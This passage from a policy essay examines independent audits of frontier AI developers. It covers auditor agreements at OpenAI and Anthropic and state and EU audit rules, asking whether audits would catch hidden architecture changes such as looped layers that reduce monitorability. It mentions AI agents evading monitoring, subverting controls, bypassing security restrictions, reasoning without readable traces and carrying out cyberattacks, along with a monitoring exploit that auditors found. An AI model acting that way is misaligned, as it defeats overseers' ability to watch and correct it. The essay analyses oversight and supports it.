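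| METR | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far? | Samples of checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they miss? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training? | The models' internals |

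Apollo's team of six has four months. Transluce has six weeks, and it and OpenAI intend to add about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions. METR's first phase covers a single training run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

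The publication terms vary too. Apollo will publish one report on what training rewarded and another on tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. Each will list questions Apollo couldn't assess. Transluce can't publish results for models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

None of the four has the job of examining an architecture change. Developers choose the architecture before pretraining, while METR's assessment starts with reinforcement learning. METR might find that a model misbehaves without the model writing down its reasons, but METR's remit doesn't include comparing that model with one built differently. Apollo comes closest, because it will judge whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, and a deeper loop could make that reasoning harder to detect. However, UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information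 to protect its intellectual property, and a company could easily classify the number of passes through a loop as intellectual property.

OpenAI has become more open about redactions since the summer. When METR and Redwood Research tested its monitoring system in July and August, they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their public summary, according to The Straits Times. Apollo, by contrast, can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can check those conclusions.

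### Information from staff conversations

Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a new model runs its loop more often on hard problems, so less of its reasoning appears as text. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish the statement, subject to redactions. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the answer in code or test results. If it finds no answer, or lacks access to the right files, it can tell readers only that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant to detectability.

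The rule makes sense because employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and an auditor should look for other evidence before publishing what one person said. But it also gives OpenAI a say over facts that nobody has written down, such as whether someone objected to a design in a meeting. OpenAI also learns that somebody has talked when Apollo asks for an attestation, and it may be able to guess who, because it selects the employees whom Apollo may meet, although Apollo can suggest names.

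### METR's proposal

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own terms. CNA reports that METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the assessment into three subjects. The first is misalignment, including what a developer's internal incidents reveal and whether training may be hiding evidence of more serious misalignment. The second is control, meaning whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm. The third is how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

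| METR's request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Private interviews | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo meets staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Timely publication | METR needs no approval | Apollo publishes two reports, but needs attestation or other proof for what staff tell it |
| Openness about limits and redactions | METR may criticise redactions | Apollo may explain redactions and list what it couldn't assess |
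| Study of internal incidents | METR may publish on them | METR gets one training run |
| Study of control | METR tested part of the monitoring in March 2026 | METR and Redwood did a pilot in the summer; a broader study awaits agreement |
| Study of research speed | Published in November with heavy redactions | Not part of the November agreements |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Anthropic's terms are closer to the proposal on almost every point.

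Architecture matters for the second of METR's three subjects, though it isn't one of them. Agents are more likely to get away with harm if they can plan it without writing anything down, so a thorough study of control would have to examine how much reasoning a model can do between readable tokens. METR could learn part of this from tests, but it would also need to know about the design to find out whether the next model will be able to do more.

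### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on the 2025 paper that asked developers to preserve monitorability. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

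OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further, and that the company had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

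The researchers gave their side on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or when. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job." He believes he was really fired because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property and invited the company to put specific concerns in writing. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports a joint letter in which the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared.

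OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. OpenAI said an investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the letter described. It said it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes but keeps individual employment matters private. It also agreed with the researchers that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

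Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has given no details, which would be normal in a personnel case but means that outsiders can't check its accusation. The researchers may not know everything the investigation found, and they have an obvious interest in having their version believed. Both sides' accounts involve contact with outside safety groups, and that alone could make other employees cautious. Wang wrote that anyone still at OpenAI who works closely with such groups "could be next".

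A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce this problem, whichever account is true. Under Anthropic's terms, an engineer can be fairly confident that explaining a flaw in the monitoring software to METR is allowed, but probably can't be as confident about explaining how the layers connect. The restriction may be too strict, but employees can at least know about it before they speak.

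### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

All three former employees see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalls that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

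thezvi agrees that the agreements fall short. They are brief, the assessors can't read Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. His most important objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An auditor of model changes would need to do exactly that, for example to find out whether a new design went through the internal review that OpenAI describes. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to the White House accord and left out Altman's pledge.

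OpenAI calls this a first phase and, according to ITPro, plans further embedded engagements in the longer term. It says the industry has no standard for embedded assessments yet, and that it developed the procedures with input from the assessors to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised METR's remit as extremely narrow, but considers the collaborations reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

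If Altman promised employee-level access, as critics say he did, they are right that a six-week review of selected tests falls short of it. There is some evidence, though, that narrow projects still produce something useful.

### How much a small team can do

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Two people worked on the summer pilot at OpenAI for three weeks. Besides the exploit that could have kept hundreds of actions from being monitored, they found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. Apollo's team of six will have roughly 100 person-weeks, compared with about six for the OpenAI pilot.

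Small projects can lead to larger ones. METR reviewed risk reports for Anthropic in October 2025, starting with a pilot, and in March and May 2026, and Anthropic gave it employee-level access in October. A company has reason to go slowly while it learns whether an outsider can keep secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time.

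Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, takes a less favourable view of Anthropic's agreement. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. Krell expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. He wants Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week and hoped that other developers would copy it.

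A rough calculation supports Krell. Six people working 46 weeks a year have 276 working weeks between them, or 138 if they spend half their time reading and in meetings. If a careful comparison of two models takes two people four weeks, the team can do about 17 a year. That is probably enough to examine each major new model, but not the hundreds of smaller changes to prompts, tools and filters. For those, the team would have to rely on automatic notices and random samples.

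The number of evaluators matters less for an architecture change, because developers make few such changes and one expert can read the relevant code in days. At Anthropic, one researcher with access to the architecture would learn more about a loop in it than six researchers without access.

A narrow pilot risks becoming permanent, because a company can cite its assessors as evidence of oversight for years without widening their remit. Early signs will be whether OpenAI goes ahead with the follow-up it intends to do with Transluce in early 2027, and whether it agrees on a scope for METR's broader study of OpenAI's monitoring.

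### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House accord. Google and Meta had also taken part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to the report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

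xAI did not take part in that study, though METR lists it among the companies that have provided access and free computing. All the model evaluations that METR lists as partnerships, from GPT-4 and an early Claude in 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The companies in METR's early study had more control over publication than Anthropic has now, but they still let METR publish its finding about serial reasoning without a chain of thought. That finding is the closest thing to a public audit of architecture so far. The study covered companies rather than particular releases, and METR designed it to be repeated, so METR could ask the same question about looped models in a second round.

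### Whether these agreements would reveal a loop

Suppose a developer builds a new model with a loop and doesn't announce it. The table gives a judgement of what each arrangement would allow, based on the terms made public so far.

| Arrangement | Learn of the loop | Check it | Publish a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early 2026 study | Perhaps, if the company discloses it | Its effects on reasoning without a chain of thought, but probably not its depth | Yes, if the company approves any non-public facts |
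| METR at Anthropic | Probably not, if architecture is closed; yes, if Anthropic can only redact it | Effects in either case; depth only if METR can see the design | Yes on effects; Anthropic can remove design details, and METR can object in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | No | No, except for effects on biological risk | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Perhaps, from code, unless OpenAI withholds it as intellectual property | Whether monitors can still detect subversion; depth only with the right code | Yes on detectability; OpenAI can redact the evidence |
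| METR at OpenAI | Perhaps, from checkpoints | Misbehaviour in one training run, but not the loop's share in causing it | Perhaps on misbehaviour; the design is outside its remit |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Perhaps, if a safety case mentions it | Whether OpenAI's tests cover the added risk | Not for models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Very likely, since it studies what happens inside the models | Yes, probably better than any of the others | Uncertain; it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

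## What an audit finding can make a company do

Under its November agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish a conclusion that OpenAI's monitors can't detect covert misbehaviour in a new model, but OpenAI can still release the model. The effect of a finding depends on who receives it and what they can do to the company.

### Seven consequences in order of force

| Consequence | What changes | What the company can still do |
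|---|---|---|
| Private report to managers | The people in charge of the model know about the problem | Ignore it without outsiders knowing |
| Report to the board | People who can dismiss the managers know too | Ignore it, if the board agrees |
| Publication | Customers, journalists and rivals know | Dispute it, or wait for the attention to pass |
| Notice to a regulator | Officials with legal powers know and may investigate | Carry on until they act |
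| Loss of insurance or contracts | The problem costs money | Carry on and bear the cost |
| Duty to respond | The company must fix the problem or justify not fixing it | Choose a weak fix or give a poor reason |
| Bar on deployment | The company must hold back or withdraw the model | Challenge the order in court |

The order is approximate. A front-page story can hurt a company more than a letter to a regulator that never opens an investigation.

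Insurance and contracts are the main ways to pressure a company without a new AI safety law. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' outstanding requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They also want governments to buy from frontier companies only if they have explicit cover for AI risks, and to include audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

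Whether a higher insurance premium persuades a developer to change its model depends on how the increase compares with what the change would cost. If an insurer charges $10 million a year more for a looped model that has failed an audit, but the loop saves the developer $200 million a year in memory chips, the developer will pay the premium and keep the loop.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that receives anything less than a fully positive audit has one month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures. The platform X could therefore reject its auditor's recommendations on systemic risk, as long as it explained why.

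### Where current rules stand

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Strongest consequence | Architecture changes | Internal use before release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Report to a board committee | Not named | Yes, during training | No stated right for the auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Publication and notice to regulators, who can use the findings in court | If the developer's own rules count them as substantial | Yes | By the developer, with redactions |
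| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; no duty to have an audit | An audit can count in a lawsuit | If the audit covers them | If the audit covers it | Designated auditors report yearly on their methods |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None, since it requires no audit | Not through an audit | Not through an audit | Developer's own reports |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
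| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Fine, restriction or withdrawal | Yes | Partly | By the evaluator, within confidentiality agreements |

### A promise to tell the board

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main commitments. Each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An independent committee of the board will receive the auditor's reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

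The commitments cover training as well as deployment, so an auditor could examine a model that only employees use. They don't mention architecture, but an auditor who has to judge whether detection works would have good reason to ask about a looped architecture that leaves less reasoning for monitors to read.

The accord's promise to fix problems has no deadline and no penalty, though it sounds like a duty to respond. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets no single testing method and creates no common, government-appointed auditor. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to CNBC. The companies accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

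### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois has the first American law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, after it passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The audit requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million a year.

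Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes an audit in which the auditor decides whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act, explains any material deviations, and recommends improvements. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the work, but the company may insist that the auditor read it on site, take no notes, and keep it confidential.

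The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The company's confidentiality terms may prevent the auditor from disclosing more.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the audit report the state will see. Latham & Watkins write that the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency receive a redacted copy, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says they receive the full report. If regulators see only the redacted copy, a company could remove a page about a loop in its model's architecture as a trade secret before anyone with legal power reads it.

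Each company must also publish a safety framework. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that the framework must describe how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new review. One company might include every new architecture, while another might count only changes that use a lot of extra computing power. An auditor checking compliance could pass both. The act also requires a public report before a release, covering topics such as languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but the legal summaries don't list architecture among its contents.

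The act is stronger on internal use. Companies must review their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

None of these legal summaries describes a duty to follow the auditor's recommendations. The Attorney General can sue over violations, but the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so the fine for a first violation could be less than the cost of the audit.

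The indirect effects may be larger. From 2027 the act prohibits material misstatements about catastrophic risk, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. If an auditor reported that a company's public claim about a model was false, the Attorney General could use that finding to begin an investigation.

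A yearly audit can't stop a release. Suppose a company releases a looped model in February 2028 and receives that year's audit report in December. The public might not read the report until January 2029, eleven months after the release, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

### A market for auditors in California

California regulates AI auditors but leaves most audits voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone in the state who sells audits of compliance with its AI laws to register, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

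SB 813 adds a higher, optional status for auditors, the independent verification organisation. To get it, an auditor must show the state that it can assess AI risks. Frontier developers don't have to hire an auditor with this status, but if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. That gives a developer some reason to buy an audit, and to choose an auditor likely to help it in court.

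Two earlier California proposals, both since dropped, would have gone further. A 2025 analysis by the California State Senate describes a version of SB 813 that would have let private organisations certify that a developer had taken care and "decertify" a model that didn't meet their requirements. Another 2025 draft, described by the California State Assembly, would have added yearly audits, starting in 2030, to SB 53, the state's main frontier AI law.

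A California law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Latham & Watkins and Cooley both write that the act requires no audit, although WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York required a single audit when a developer first qualified. The New York State Senate's *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026), a bill from May, would add third-party verification, but it was in committee when last listed.

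In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting) in July 2026. Independent verification organisations are a key part of the bill. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea and helped draft the bill, wants the government to license such organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. OpenAI supports the part of the bill on independent verification. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

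### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act grants the strongest powers, but to a regulator instead of an auditor. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for access to the source code.

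The Commission can then request that the company comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, that is

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion,

or 500 times the highest penalty in Illinois. These enforcement powers have applied only since August 2026, so nobody knows how readily the Commission will use them.

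The act does not require outside audits, though NPR reports that it recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must normally engage outside evaluators and give any available reports to the AI Office. The evaluators control publication of the reports, subject to their confidentiality agreements.

The rules partly cover internal use. Signatories assess risks during development, but the full Model Report is due only when the model reaches the market. A company could therefore use a looped model internally for months before the AI Office received the full report.

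### What OpenAI had to report about Astra

OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, so two sets of rules applied when it released Astra in Europe.

The AI Act itself required OpenAI to keep technical documentation that the AI Office could request. The documentation must state the model's "architecture and number of parameters" and describe the key design choices and the reasons for them. If Astra loops its layers, OpenAI should have recorded the loop and its reasons for using it.

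The Code requires the company to include part of this in the Model Report, which it must send without waiting for a request. But the report only needs to describe the architecture at a high level, so OpenAI could arguably have written that Astra runs some layers repeatedly without saying how many times.

If OpenAI followed the rules, it should have told European officials about any loop, while the public learned of it from The Information. Signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Officials could check OpenAI's description against the code but are not required to, and OpenAI did not have to get an outside auditor to confirm it.

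### California's proposed shutdown power

California could soon have stronger powers than Illinois. On 16 November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency published recommendations prepared with outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that these would require large developers to accept independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control.

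According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

None of this is law yet. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislature returns on 7 December. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Wiblin thinks a court challenge is a bigger risk than Congress overriding the state, though he is campaigning for the plan and may be optimistic about its chances (*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

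The shutdown power would probably not have applied to Astra's design, because a moderate fall in monitorability makes a later disaster harder to prevent but is not an imminent catastrophe. The testing requirement would matter more, because an auditor present during training could object to a loop before the developer built its product around it.

### Whether audits check corporate control

The case for audits as a check on companies' control over their models rests on four premises:

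1. The company alone decides how to change its models.
2. Outsiders can't judge a change without the company's private evidence.
3. An independent auditor can obtain that evidence and judge it.
4. The auditor's finding alters what the company does.

**The company alone decides** on a model's design. No outsider had to approve Astra's architecture, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed what it is. But companies decide under pressure from investors, customers and rivals. A developer that gives up a cheaper design may lose business to one that adopts it, which is why Pachocki and the dismissed OpenAI researchers all want the industry to act together. Auditing one company does little to relieve this pressure. In the case of Grok's prompt edit, someone had bypassed the company's review, so the company hadn't properly decided on the change.

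Outsiders need private evidence to detect hidden changes. They can't find Astra's serial depth, or a flaw in OpenAI's internal monitoring, through ordinary conversations with a model. Audits are less necessary for visible changes. Users noticed the flattering GPT-4o and the altered Grok without private evidence, and their complaints were enough because the behaviour was obvious in ordinary use.

Auditors who can obtain the evidence may still struggle to judge the risk. METR and Redwood found a serious monitoring flaw at OpenAI in three weeks once they could read the code, but the accounting firms that audited online platforms often declined to judge systemic risk at all, even when a company had cooperated fully. The science of evaluation is also immature. Anka Reuel, who studies it at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations get less accurate as AI systems become more complex, and that testing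 several agents together is "a mess". An auditor can determine how often a loop runs much more confidently than whether the loop makes a disaster more likely.

An audit finding sometimes changes a company's decision. OpenAI said it patched the monitoring flaws that affected its production safeguards and fixed the jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5. The worst polluters in Gujarat cut their emissions when auditors began to report the true levels.

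Other findings changed little or nothing. X rejected its auditor's recommendations and hired another firm. Pornhub failed on the protection of minors two years in a row. OpenAI released Astra even though Apollo's alignment tests had been inconclusive.

The companies mostly acted on findings when the fix was easy, as with a software patch, or when ignoring them risked a serious penalty, as in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant. X would have had to change how its service worked. Removing a loop from a finished model is more like X's case than a software patch, because the developer might have to train the model again. A finding about architecture is therefore much more likely to change the decision if it arrives before training.

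The argument is only as strong as all its steps together. Suppose an auditor gets the necessary evidence 70% of the time, judges it correctly in 70% of those cases, and persuades the company in half of the cases that remain. The audit then corrects a bad decision

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 25% of the time.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out decisions that a company makes more carefully because it expects an audit. But they show why better tests alone aren't enough. Even if the auditor had perfect access and judgement, the figure would be only 50%, because the company would still ignore half of the findings.

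Audits make it harder for companies to hide what they are doing, but do little to restrict their conduct unless a regulator, a customer or an insurer acts on the result.

### Objections and replies

People may wrongly treat a clean audit as proof that a model is safe. Before the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, auditors had visited garment factories inside it to check working conditions, not the building's structure. Similarly, an Illinois auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework did not cover architecture.

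Stating the scope and expiry date of each finding helps only people who read the report. A safer rule would ban companies from advertising that a model has "passed an audit" unless they state what the auditor examined. A bad audit can be worse than none, which is a good reason to make audits narrower and report their limits more honestly, but not to leave the developer as the only judge.

Auditors may come to serve the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state's experts recommend that officials consider assigning evaluations themselves, and that the state revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence.

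OpenAI and Anthropic supported the new laws in Illinois and California. They may have wanted outside scrutiny, or preferred mild rules to strict ones. Their support doesn't prove regulatory capture, but it isn't evidence that the rules are strong either. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would reduce the risk of capture more than licensing alone.

Under the two-stage rule described earlier, a developer would have to wait for an auditor perhaps a few times a year. This would slow useful work less than a four-week audit of every change. The developer could also fix an urgent safety problem without waiting and have the auditor check the fix afterwards.

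The cost of an audit matters less. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. California's experts also suggest a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for public computing. This seems a mistake, because it would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a superficial one.

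A developer that waits might still lose ground to a foreign competitor that doesn't. This is a reasonable objection to long delays before every release, but a much weaker objection to reviewing the design before training, because a training run takes months and the auditor can read the code in days.

Audits could protect large companies from smaller competitors, which can't hire compliance staff as easily. Illinois mostly avoids this by exempting developers with $500 million or less in revenue from the audit. But a small company could train a dangerous model before it earned much. A simple notice and a subsidised audit would suit such a company better than a full exemption or the full requirements.

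The pressure could also be indirect. If insurers and government buyers start demanding audits from everyone, a startup may have to buy one that the law doesn't require. A common fund could pay for that audit.

The industry group TechNet complained that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. His reply addresses whether anyone can carry out the audits, but not whether unelected auditors should decide what is safe.

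TechNet is right about the lack of standards. If two competent auditors can disagree about the same model, neither should make the final decision on its release. The auditor should report facts and a reasoned opinion, and an official who answers to elected leaders should decide whether to stop the model. The early version of SB 813 mixed these roles by letting private organisations certify and decertify models.

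**Power for governments.** Officials who have the final decision could misuse their power. A governor could use a shutdown order against a company that criticised him, or a national government could use audit reports to learn how to build better weapons. California's proposal sensibly lets a court suspend an order and requires officials to lift it when the danger passes. Requiring officials to publish their reasons, apart from dangerous details, would make abuse harder. These protections matter more for stronger powers, so a shutdown power needs far more of them than a duty to publish an audit.

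### Other checks on developers

A company's board, unlike an auditor, can see any document and replace the chief executive. But boards have trouble using that power when staff and investors oppose them. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Board members also depend on managers for most of what they know about a model. An audit addressed directly to the board would reduce that dependence, but it couldn't make the board act.

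Lawsuits can be much more expensive for a company than the fines in Illinois, and they don't require lawmakers to predict which changes will be dangerous. In November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents had carried out. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and the plaintiff has to show what caused it. If a change to a model made an attack slightly more likely, the victims may never find out. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

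Audits could make lawsuits more effective by recording what a company knew, so a company may try to avoid receiving bad news in writing. Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege before their first audits. Privilege can keep some documents out of court. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices, while keeping developers responsible for harm.

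Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. Illinois will prohibit retaliation against "covered" employees who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. According to Latham & Watkins, covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who designs a loop might not qualify, even though she would be among the first to know how deep the model was. The protection, as the firm describes it, is for reports to the authorities, so it might not cover an employee who told METR. California's experts want to extend that state's protections to contractors and former employees. It would help audits of architecture more to protect everyone who works on a frontier model, and to cover what they tell licensed auditors.

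Still, protected employees can't replace auditors. They may not see the whole system, and they usually speak up when something already seems wrong. An auditor can examine a change that nobody inside the company has thought to question.

Licensing would reverse the present arrangement by requiring a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Cooley cites Vietnam, whose AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes. Under such a rule, a developer can't release a model despite an adverse finding. But a licensing office needs the same scarce experts as an auditor, and its officials will rarely be blamed for blocking a useful model out of caution.

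Requiring a licence is most justified for changes that could remove monitoring altogether, such as letting a model carry unreadable reasoning from one token to the next. For a loop that keeps serial depth within a verified limit, it would be enough at first to require an audit before training and oblige the company to respond to the findings.
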